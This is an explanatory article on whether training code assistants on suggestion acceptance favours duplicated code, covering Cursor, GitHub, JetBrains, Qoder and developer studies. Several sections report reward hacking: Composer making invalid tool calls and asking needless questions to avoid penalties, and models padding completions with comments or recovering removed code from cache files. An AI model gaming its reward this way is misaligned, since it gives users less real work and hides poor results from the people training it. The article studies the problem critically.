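# Does training code models on suggestion acceptance reward duplicated code over shared abstractions?

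## What is suggestion acceptance, and what could it miss?

A code assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code, either inside a developer's editor or as an agent that carries out a whole task. A developer accepts a suggestion by adding it to their code, and the assistant can record whether they do. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. Companies report this rate to their customers, and at least one company trains a model on acceptances.

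Acceptance is a quick judgement on a small piece of code. Whether that code improves the project also depends on the rest of the codebase and on what happens to the code later. Developers can easily miss duplication, because a suggestion may look fine even when the same logic already exists in another file. If they accept such copies as readily as code that reuses existing logic, training on acceptance might teach assistants to duplicate code.

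### What counts as acceptance

Inline completion is the simplest case. As the developer types, the editor shows dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor, which may suggest the rest of a line or a whole block. In VS Code, Tab accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line (Microsoft, *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*). Developers can also keep typing something else, which *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes as an implicit rejection.

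A next-edit suggestion proposes a change related to one the developer has just made, possibly elsewhere in the file. For example, after a developer adds a parameter to a function, the assistant may offer to update code that uses the function. In VS Code, pressing Tab once jumps to the proposed edit, and pressing it again accepts the edit. These edits can remove lines as well as add them, so JetBrains counts both, according to *AI activity and impact*, its guide to the usage statistics for its editors. JetBrains also calculates its acceptance rate from lines of code, not from suggestions.

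Acceptance is less clearly defined for coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit several files to complete a task. In *Lines of Code metrics*, GitHub warns customers that its agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and the sample record shows an agent adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947 with an acceptance count of zero. In VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the Copilot agent's edits are already on disk when the developer chooses Keep or Undo, and staging the files for a commit counts as Keep. One setting, in a mode that Microsoft will remove in February 2027, keeps the edits automatically after a delay unless the developer stops the countdown.

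A developer who ignores an inline completion has rejected it, but JetBrains counts every line written by Junie or Codex, two of the agents available in its editors, as accepted until somebody rolls it back. A high acceptance rate for an agent and a low one for inline completion are therefore hardly comparable, and Cursor's *Analytics API* sensibly keeps the two counts apart. The definition of acceptance can be arbitrary in other ways too. For code that appears in a chat window, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as acceptance but not a press of Ctrl+C.

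Agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can review before it joins the project. Researchers usually count a merge as acceptance. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), for example, treats merged pull requests as accepted and those closed without a merge as rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars, and by that measure 6,774 of them (61%) were accepted. Merging must often take more thought than pressing Tab, but 1,249 of those pull requests had no human comment.

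None of these events depends on what happens to the code afterwards. For example, Anthropic reports the lines that users accepted in sessions with its agent Claude Code, but does not track whether users later deleted them. Tracking that would measure retention, which is whether accepted code is still present after a stated time.

### From a count to a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model on a count like this. The model produces varied outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes doing this with acceptances and rejections in the code editor Cursor. A company can also use acceptance without RL, by filtering out suggestions that developers would probably reject or by choosing the candidate model with the highest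 acceptance rate.

What a company presumably wants is code that helps the developer now and leaves the project maintainable, which means cheap and safe to change later. Nobody can measure that in the second after a keypress, so acceptance serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true value of an output *y* in a situation *x* as *r\**(*x*, *y*) and the proxy reward as *r̃*(*x*, *y*). The difference is the proxy gap:

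Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r\**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*)

A gap between acceptance and code quality does no harm if acceptance still ranks suggestions in the right order. Suppose calling an existing function is better than copying its contents. If developers accept both equally often, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If they accept the copy more often, training pushes the model toward duplicating code.

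Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition from Skalse and co-authors, under which optimising the proxy reward must lower expected performance on the true objective. Neither definition requires intent to cheat. A model that began to duplicate more code because developers kept accepting the duplicates would fit the looser definition, and it would fit the stricter one if the projects ended up worse off.

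Acceptance still has some value as a proxy. GitHub tells managers that a rising acceptance rate suggests growing trust and usefulness, which seems fair but incomplete. Pappu and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks check whether code runs and passes hidden tests, while users may also care about readable code, good comments and suggestions that stop at a natural place. Acceptance can reflect some of these preferences, but it may miss qualities that the developer cannot see, or has no reason to look for, when accepting a suggestion.

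### One money amount, three suggestions

Suppose an online shop keeps this helper in a file called `money.py`:

```python
def parse_amount(text):
    return Decimal(text.replace(",", ""))
```

It removes the comma from "1,250.00" and returns the number 1250.00. A developer working in another file, `orders.py`, has to import a supplier's price list and needs exactly this. The assistant could write the logic afresh on the spot:

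```python
price = Decimal(row["price"].replace(",", ""))
```

Or it could call the helper:

```python
price = parse_amount(row["price"])
```

Suppose `refunds.py` and `payroll.py` already contain their own versions of the line. The assistant could then go further by extracting one new shared function from the similar code and changing every file to call it, most likely while working as an agent.

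The helper and the extracted function are both abstractions, meaning shared functions, classes or modules that several places use instead of each holding a copy. Parnas (1972) made the classic argument for them in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, advising designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hide each one inside its own module. How the shop reads a money amount is such a decision. Extracting the function is a refactoring, which Martin Fowler defines as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour.

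When deciding whether to accept the copy, the developer can check it by reading, because all of its logic is on one line. The call is shorter but needs an import statement, and whether it is correct depends on code in `money.py`, so the developer must open that file or trust the name. The extraction edits several files, including some the developer never asked about, and if done properly it leaves the behavior of the old features unchanged. On today's price list all three produce the same number, and a test of the import would pass for each.

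Six months later the shop takes on a German supplier, who writes the same amount as "1.250,00". The old rule strips the comma and returns 1.25, a thousand times too low, without raising an error. A developer notices the mistake in an invoice and changes `parse_amount` to handle both formats. This also fixes the price import if `orders.py` calls the helper. But if it has its own copy, the import keeps recording €1,250 items at €1.25, and searching for `parse_amount` won't find the copy because it doesn't contain that name. The acceptance log still lists the copy as a success, although one repair would have fixed refunds and payroll too if the assistant had extracted the shared function.

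The example is designed to make copying look bad. If the rule never changed, the copy would cause almost no trouble. If the rule changed only for invoices, a shared function would also apply the change where it doesn't belong.

### The four types of code clone

Programmers call the copied line a code clone, meaning a piece of code that is identical or similar to another. Clones existed long before language models. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) cites studies in which duplicated code made up about 5% to 20% of a software system. Researchers sort clones into four types by how the two pieces differ, as defined in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020). Each example below is a clone of `parse_amount`.

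A Type 1 clone is identical except for spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def parse_amount(text):  # accepts "1,250.00"
    return Decimal( text.replace(",", "") )
```

A Type 2 clone may also have different names and literal values, such as numbers or strings, but keeps the same structure:

```python
def read_price(field):
    return Decimal(field.replace(",", ""))
```

In a Type 3 clone somebody has added, removed or modified whole statements, often to meet a new requirement. This one also copes with a dollar sign:

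```python
def read_price(field):
    return Decimal(field.strip("$").replace(",", ""))
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def read_price(field):
    return Decimal("".join(c for c in field if c != ","))
```

Clones of Types 1 to 3 have similar text, while Type 4 clones are similar only in behaviour. The border between Types 3 and 4 is unclear, and Svajlenko and Roy note that researchers disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be to count as either. They also found that very few detection tools look for Type 4 clones, and that those tools are not very good at finding them. This matters for code assistants because a model can duplicate a helper without having its text in context, by writing the same logic from what it learned in training. The result may share little wording with the original.

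Detection tools also usually ignore anything shorter than 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens (the names, symbols and values that make up code), because tiny matches are mostly noise. `parse_amount` has two lines and about 20 tokens, so a typical tool would miss every clone above, including the exact copy. Counts of clones in a codebase can therefore leave out a lot of duplication of the size that inline completion produces.

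### Four claims that can each be false

The suspicion that acceptance training favours duplication breaks into four claims:

1. Companies train or select models on acceptance.
2. Developers accept duplicates at least as readily as suggestions that reuse existing code.
3. Training amplifies that preference, so that the model duplicates more than it otherwise would.
4. The added duplication is costly.

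The first claim is true of Cursor's Tab model, by Jackson and colleagues' own account, but it could still be false of most coding agents, whose makers might train them on whether tests pass. Developers might like short calls to familiar helpers, which would make the second claim false. And the extra copies might be small, short-lived or in code that nobody edits again, so they would do little harm even if the rest of the argument held.

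Claim 3 needs the most care because neither low quality nor duplication in AI-written code proves it by itself. A model might duplicate code because the public code it learned from is full of duplicates. The helper might also be missing from the model's context. Microsoft explains that Copilot's inline suggestions draw on the current file and other open files, so if `money.py` is closed, the model may receive no information about `parse_amount`. An agent can search the repository, but *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) suggests that it too may work from only the part it is given or finds. In that study, 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named something that already existed outside the change, though not all of those comments were about missed reuse. Such comments become more common as repositories grow, but Farrag found no robust difference in this trend between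 agents' and humans' pull requests.

All of these causes would produce duplicates even in a model never trained on acceptances. A proper test of claim 3 would need to compare the same model with and without acceptance training, on the same tasks, with the helper equally available to both.

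## How is acceptance used to train code models?

A company can use acceptance as a reward, as a filter or as a test for which model to release. It can also collect accepted and rejected suggestions as preference data, which pairs better and worse outputs for the same piece of code, and train the model on the comparison.

Using acceptances as rewards or preference data changes what a model writes, so it could teach the model to duplicate code. A filter just hides some suggestions from an unchanged model, and a release test is used to choose among existing models. Any of these four uses can raise the acceptance rate, so a company's announcement of a higher rate is not evidence that it trained on acceptances.

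### Cursor Tab: acceptance as the reward

Tab, the model that predicts a developer's next edit in Cursor, is the clearest case of training a model with acceptance as a reward. It runs whenever somebody types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues wanted it to make fewer unwanted suggestions, which distract people from their work. The model should show nothing when the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit.

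They explain the method with a simplified reward:

- 0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the developer rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. Cursor could move the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, a reward of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one would raise it to 40%.

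The formula also ranks the suggestions that clear the threshold. If developers accept one version of a line 40% of the time and another 30% of the time, the first has three times the expected reward. The formula doesn't depend on the rest of the codebase, so a copy and a call to a shared function get different expected rewards only if developers accept them at different rates. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere and suggest more. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether larger suggestions get higher or lower rewards.

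To raise this reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The policy is the model seen as a set of probabilities. In a state *s* (the code and the position of the cursor) it takes an action *a*, which is either a particular suggestion or none, with probability *π*(*a* | *s*). The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters *θ* so that the average reward *J* goes up:

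∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) ]

Accepting a suggestion makes it more likely in similar situations, with a weight of 0.75, and rejecting it makes it less likely, with a weight of 0.25. This training doesn't require knowing why the developer accepted the suggestion.

The average in that equation is taken over the current model's own suggestions. Once training changes the model, the logged acceptances are for an older version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new model and collect new reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In the online shop described earlier, the damage from a copied line went unnoticed for six months, which is enough time for more than 2,000 rounds.

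The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and developers would again accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. These results are good evidence that the model learned when to show nothing, but they don't show whether the code inside the suggestions changed much.

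Repeating the experiment takes a very large number of users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reconstruction built on Continue, an open-source coding plug-in. The reconstruction counts a suggestion as accepted if the developer presses Tab within 10 seconds. The team didn't have enough users, so it had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters scored 6.5. Only the small model had trained on this kind of score, so the comparison favors it. The reconstruction tests the software reasonably well, but no developer accepted or rejected any suggestions in the experiment.

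### Composer: rewards from users' reactions

Composer is Cursor's own model for agent work. Companies usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these environments reproduce the computer much better than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on how real users respond.

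Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests, including its internal benchmark, CursorBench. If no results are significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Most interactions with the agent are still short, and Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

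Cursor hasn't published the reward, but it has published results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which splits users between two versions. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Persistence and complaints are more informative than a keypress accepting a suggestion, but Cursor doesn't say whether either is part of the reward, or how long an edit has to survive to count as persisting.

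Two reward hacks emerged during this training. The first involved tool calls, which an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a second, less obvious hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Some such questions are useful, but the reward kept favoring them even when there were too many, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

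Both hacks avoid a bad score by not submitting anything that could earn one. Tab's reward also allows this, since showing no suggestion always earns zero. This is intended for inline completion, where the developer just keeps typing, but an agent that does the same leaves its user waiting for the work they asked for.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are not very worried about hacks like these. They argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. They add that increasing the reward must improve the model "if our reward truly captures what users want". The argument depends mostly on that condition, which is plausible for broken tool calls because they leave the user with nothing. But a user whose agent has written a second `parse_amount` in another file has working code and no reason to complain.

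Users' reactions are only one part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large RL stage in simulated sessions, with a reward for correct, succinct code that follows software engineering principles, plus extra rewards for coding style and communication. Rewarding succinctness and good engineering could discourage duplicated code, depending on how Cursor scores them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes some training tasks for the next version in which the agent starts from a codebase with a feature removed and has to rebuild the feature until the tests pass.

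### Accepted and rejected code as preference data

A reward scores each suggestion separately, whereas preference training compares suggestions made in the same situation. Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes preference training for Qoder NEXT, a model that suggests sequences of edits. The log includes accepted sequences, rejected sequences, and cases where a user accepts the first few edits and then changes the later ones by hand.

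Accepted and rejected sequences often begin in the same way. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a developer wants to change a user's name, save the record and print "Done". The model suggests changing the name, deleting the user and printing "Done". Only the middle step is wrong, but ordinary preference training lowers the probability of the whole sequence, including the correct steps, and the model ends up suggesting too little. Qoder's training algorithm, ActionRL, finds the first step at which the sequences differ and trains only on the choice made there. Alibaba Cloud retrains and redeploys the model every 24 hours, and reports a 65% higher acceptance rate after this training.

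A developer's correction can be more informative than the rejection. If the model suggests `obj.getName()` and the developer changes it to `obj.getDisplayName()`, the log contains both the worse answer and the better one. Replacing a copied line with a call to `parse_amount` would likewise teach the model to reuse code, but a developer can only make that correction if they know the helper exists.

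Before using any acceptance data, Alibaba Cloud also trains Qoder NEXT to create some abstractions. This first training stage uses simulated edits, and one kind moves a block of code into a new function and puts a call in its place. Alibaba Cloud doesn't report whether later training on developers' choices makes the model do this more or less often.

Augment, another maker of code assistants, trains its models on more than acceptances. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) explains that Augment records the state of the repository and the sequence of text changes in the editor, because asking developers to choose between two completions would disrupt their work. It uses these records to train a reward model, which predicts how good a completion is, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the code model to write completions that score higher. The data come from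 Augment's own development work and from users who opted in, and exclude customers' proprietary code.

The method gave Augment 100 times more training data for its reward model than valid comparison pairs would have supplied. On an internal benchmark, it helped about as much as doubling the size of the completion model. Augment's system clearly learns from developers, but Dong doesn't disclose which text changes count in a completion's favour, so the system may or may not learn from acceptance. A model rewarded when developers accept a completion could learn something quite different from one rewarded when they leave it unedited or later type similar code by hand.

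### Filters on what developers see

In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar examined GitHub Copilot's editor extension and found that it used a small statistical model as a filter. The model calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimates the chance of acceptance.

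JetBrains has published much more about its filters. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers see only 31% of the completions the company's model generates and accept 31% of those they see, so about one generated completion in ten ends up in the code. The researchers trained two kinds of small classifier on logs of accepted, rejected and ignored completions. The trigger model uses signals such as typing speed to determine whether to generate a completion, and the filter model evaluates each generated completion and can hide it.

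In A/B tests, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin, but the share of code that developers wrote with the help of completion fell by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group. The trigger model's test, with more than 1,700 users per group, showed a significant fall of 2.4%. Evidently, the acceptance rate can rise by almost half without developers getting more code from the tool, and they may even get less.

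Filters also bias any later training on the log. Developers can't accept or reject a suggestion that a filter hides, so the log never shows when the filter was wrong to hide one. To avoid this bias, de Moor and colleagues have to switch off the existing classifiers while they collect new training data, which makes the product noticeably worse. A company that trained its main model on filtered logs would have the same problem. For example, if the filter had learned to hide unfamiliar calls to shared functions, the model would get few chances to learn that some developers want them.

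### Acceptance as a release test

According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest acceptance rate possible. GitHub doesn't say whether it did this through training, filtering or the choice of model. It later realised that focusing heavily on the rate could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions".

Suppose each line of a suggestion independently has an 80% chance of matching what the developer wants, and the developer accepts only if every line matches. A one-line suggestion then has an 80% chance of acceptance and a five-line suggestion has a 33% chance (0.8⁵), so the shorter one has the higher acceptance rate. But if each line has 40 characters, the short suggestion adds an average of 32 characters to the code and the long one adds 66, so counting accepted characters reverses the order.

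GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the characters of a suggestion that stay in the developer's final code. It reports 20% more of them for its newer completion model, and a 12% higher acceptance rate. It uses both measures in A/B tests and releases a model only if the improvements are statistically significant.

An early version of the new model had the opposite problem. After RL training, it favoured longer completions too strongly and filled them with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding. Comments would be an easy way to lengthen a completion because they can't break the code and a developer may not bother to delete them.

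The RL reward that GitHub describes covers whether the code is valid and follows the project's style, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it saves the developer effort. In offline tests, a language model scores completions on the same three qualities. One of its criteria is "duplication/overlap", which probably refers to repeating the code immediately before the cursor, since GitHub says elsewhere in the article that chat models do this. A completion that reimplements a helper from another file wouldn't overlap with that code.

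GitHub did not use acceptance in the training it describes for next-edit suggestions. It first trained a model on internal pull requests, but the model was so reluctant to edit unfinished code that it did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the final changes but not the order in which a developer made them, and they include almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions and trained the model to predict their edits. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a large reasoning model graded the suggestions for correctness and for how easy the change was to read on the screen.

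GitHub measured acceptance in the final stage, when it tested the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests. For three releases in 2025, it published the changes from the model then in use. The last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate the overall change in the number of suggestions developers accepted.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
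|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November releases look similar to Cursor's Tab result. The acceptance rate rose, while the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same or fell slightly. GitHub's users may have wanted this, since the company had received complaints that the model suggested too much.

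Release tests still have some influence on how the model behaves. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May version. If some candidates duplicated more code than others, and developers accepted duplicated code more often, the tests could have favoured a model that duplicates. This selection would have a much weaker effect than updating a model after every accepted suggestion, but in the same direction.

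JetBrains made a similar division for Mellum, its family of completion models with 4 billion parameters. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary training the model still wrote verbose code and sometimes offered useless placeholders in empty functions. They had it produce several completions for the same position and had a language model judge which were good and bad. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred completions more likely without a separate reward model. The abstract mentions "feedback from real-world scenarios", but the labels in the training the paper describes came from the judging model.

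A language model's ratings are an imperfect substitute for a developer's. When the team compared several automatic measures with people's ratings of how useful completions were, a language-model judge had an agreement score of 0.5 on multi-line completions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A simple count of matching lines scored 0.61. The paper reports acceptance as a measure of the finished product. In Python, for instance, developers accepted 34% of suggestions from a production version of Mellum that runs in the cloud, and 26% from a much smaller model that runs on their own computers.

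The code editor company Zed also reports acceptance as an outcome. Zed says it trained its edit-prediction model Zeta2 by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% better than its predecessor's. For the next version, Zed reported that acceptance rose by only 0.51%, but explicit rejections fell by 4.10% and the model needed a third as many output tokens.

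Cognition, which makes the editor Windsurf, is critical of acceptance rates. Its *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a company can raise the rate by showing suggestions only when the model is very confident, and that the resulting assistant might make only one obvious suggestion an hour. Cognition decided to keep the frequency of suggestions constant and aim for each suggestion to write or delete more code. The new model produced 54% more characters per prediction on average at the same acceptance rate.

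Cognition used RL for this but hasn't published the reward. It says that an early version of the model would try to make a file runnable again when a user had just typed `def`, the start of a Python function, and was obviously still writing. Some users found the finished model too aggressive and others found it too timid, so Windsurf now lets them choose how aggressive it is.

### How many models are tuned on acceptance?

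The phrase "often tuned on acceptance" is accurate only if tuning includes filters and release tests. Cursor, GitHub, JetBrains and Zed all consider acceptance when they evaluate their inline suggestions, but among the documented systems, only Cursor Tab and Qoder NEXT clearly use acceptances to change the model directly. Composer is similar, but its reward is based on users' reactions more generally.

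GitHub may now use acceptance to train its models too. Since April 24, 2026, it has trained models on interaction data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who haven't opted out. This data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified. GitHub reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several languages. It doesn't say whether it uses an accepted suggestion as a reward, as one side of a preference pair or as an example to imitate.

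Academic research does little to fill this gap, probably because few researchers have access to millions of Tab presses. Most of the completion methods covered in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of RL rewards, use the code that originally stood at the same spot, for example by comparing the model's output with it. Pappu and colleagues discuss Tab presses as a sign of what users prefer, but they built their own preference data artificially, mostly by labeling a piece of code from the same file as good and a random piece from a different file as bad.

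There is less evidence on agents. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes training the agent model SWE-1.6 with RL in a growing number of environments, much like the simulated sessions used to train Composer 2. Claims about acceptance training that hold for inline completion may therefore not apply to the agents that now write whole features.

None of the reward hacks these companies describe involves duplicated code. The hacks include broken tool calls, needless questions and padded comments. Cursor also found Composer 2 writing long chains of reasoning into code comments. Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and, on another task, decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. The lack of reported duplication is only weak evidence that acceptance training doesn't encourage copying. Cursor caught its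 hacks by monitoring what the model did during a task or how often it edited, and anyone who reads a completion can see that it is stuffed with comments. To notice that a model has started writing second versions of existing helpers, a company would have to compare each suggestion with the rest of the repository, and none of these accounts describes such a check.

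## What do developers judge when they accept code?

A developer can reject a suggestion for duplicating code only if they notice the duplication. Whether they notice it depends on how long they look, what they check and whether they look beyond the suggestion. The most detailed observations date from 2022, when GitHub Copilot was new and often wrote a line or two at a time. More recent research mostly covers people reviewing agents' pull requests, which contain more code but which reviewers have more time to read.

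### A few seconds before pressing Tab

For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal, Fourney and Horvitz had 21 programmers at Microsoft complete a short coding task with Copilot. Each participant then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they were doing at each moment. Copilot showed them 1,024 suggestions in total, and they accepted 34%.

The participants spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code (14%). But there were so many suggestions that each one got little attention. On average, participants accepted or rejected a suggestion about six seconds after it appeared.

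Developers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later. Some wanted to see the code with syntax highlighting, which the grey ghost text lacks, and others wanted to see what Copilot would write next. In one example, Copilot was writing a class line by line and suggested a call to a `cost` method that didn't exist yet, so the developer couldn't judge the line until Copilot had written the method.

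When participants put off checking a suggestion until after accepting it, they spent a median of two seconds on it before accepting, or 6.5 seconds including the later checking. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. The two groups of suggestions were about equally long, so length doesn't explain why participants put off checking.

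Developers may press Tab to examine a suggestion more closely or because they want to keep it. The acceptance log records both as the same event, so a reward based only on the keypress is the same in both cases.

These programmers also had little reason to worry about duplication. They worked for at most about 20 minutes on code they would never have to maintain, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. People working on their own projects may well be more careful.

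### Looking for a familiar shape

*Grounded Copilot* (2022), by Barke, James and Polikarpova, describes what developers check in those few seconds. The researchers observed 20 programmers, who switched between two ways of working. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. In "exploration", the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find a suitable function or approach.

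Programmers in acceleration mode checked suggestions for function names, variable names or control structures that they expected to see, which the study calls pattern matching. One rejected a loop immediately because they wanted a recursive solution, and another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. One participant compared each suggestion with a mental picture of the code and trusted closer matches more.

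This is a sensible way to check code quickly, but it catches duplication only if the developer already has the existing function in mind. In the earlier online shop example, a developer who plans to call `parse_amount` will see at once that the copied line is different, but one who plans to strip the comma and convert the text to a number will find that the copy matches the plan.

Programmers spent longer on suggestions when they were exploring. They often opened a pane with several suggestions, compared them and sometimes combined pieces of different ones. This gave them more time to notice duplicated code, but they were exploring because they didn't know how to do the task, so they were probably also less likely to know which helpers the project already had.

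When a suggestion called existing code, participants made an extra check that the function was real. Two of the study's tasks involved adding to a chat application with its own library. One participant accepted a call to `handshake()`, looked for the function, found that it didn't exist and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`. Experiences like this made participants wary: "Each time it uses something else from the context, I usually double check." Copied code doesn't need this check, so reuse had a small disadvantage. That disadvantage has probably shrunk since 2022 if newer assistants invent fewer function names.

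Much of the variation in acceptance comes from what the programmer is doing at the time, not from the code. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used the data from the 21 programmers to predict which suggestions they would accept. The predictions were 62% accurate without information about what the programmer was doing, and 84% accurate with it. For example, participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next. For training, this variation is mostly noise and should average out over millions of suggestions, unless duplicated code and calls to shared code tend to be suggested at different moments.

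### What reviewers want from an agent's pull request

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Most did not consider AI authorship alone a reason for rejection. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project and evidence, beyond passing the automated checks, that it worked. They also wanted a contributor who answered questions and someone to take responsibility for the code after the merge.

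A pull request could meet all of these reasonable demands and still contain a second `parse_amount`. A reviewer can assess scope, rationale and test results from the pull request itself, but can find a duplicate only by remembering the original or searching for it.

The evidence on how carefully people review AI-generated code is mixed. Duma and co-authors, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing in the rest. But Zhong and co-authors analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds suggest that reviewers haven't generally become less vigilant, although they could also mean that the code needed more fixing.

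Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 review comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. According to Farrag's discussion of the study, functional correctness was the most common theme and refactoring was second, so reviewers evidently care about the structure of agents' code. But none of the themes was specifically about knowledge of the wider project, such as which helpers already exist.

### Redundant code and mild reactions

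Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents often ignore existing code they could reuse, and that reviewers react more mildly to agents' work than to people's. The first finding is more convincing than the second.

To measure duplication, the researchers took 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source Python project. They expected language models to produce mainly Type 4 clones, which ordinary detection tools tend to miss, so they used CodeSage-Large, a model that converts each function into a vector (a list of numbers). Functions that do similar things get similar vectors.

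For each pull request, they collected the functions that were already in the repository and the functions that the change added. They used a tool called PyRef to exclude functions that somebody had only moved or renamed. They then compared every new function with every existing one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The highest similarity is the pull request's Max Redundancy Score (MRS):

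MRS(*P*) = max { cos(*v*(*f*), *v*(*g*)) : *f* ∈ *F*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *g* ∈ *F*ₒₗ𝒹 }

Here *v*(*f*) is the vector for a new function *f*, and *v*(*g*) is the vector for an existing function *g*. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.35 and 0.9, its MRS is 0.9. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum rather than the average because one rewritten core function can cause trouble later even if everything else in the change is original.

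The average score was 0.2867 for agents' pull requests and 0.1532 for people's, a statistically significant ratio of 1.87 (*p* < 0.001). Simpler measures would not have shown this difference. In a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents and people added almost the same number of lines on average (23.8 and 23.0), and very few changes by either group contained highly complex code.

An average of 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of the code is duplicated. The paper's comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of new functions in each pull request. The maximum similarity score tends to rise with that number, even if each function is no more redundant. For example, if similarity scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average maximum would be 0.5 for one new function and 0.75 for three.

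The averages are also surprisingly low for the best match in a whole repository. This may be because pull requests with no new functions counted as zero, in which case agents could score higher just by adding functions more often.

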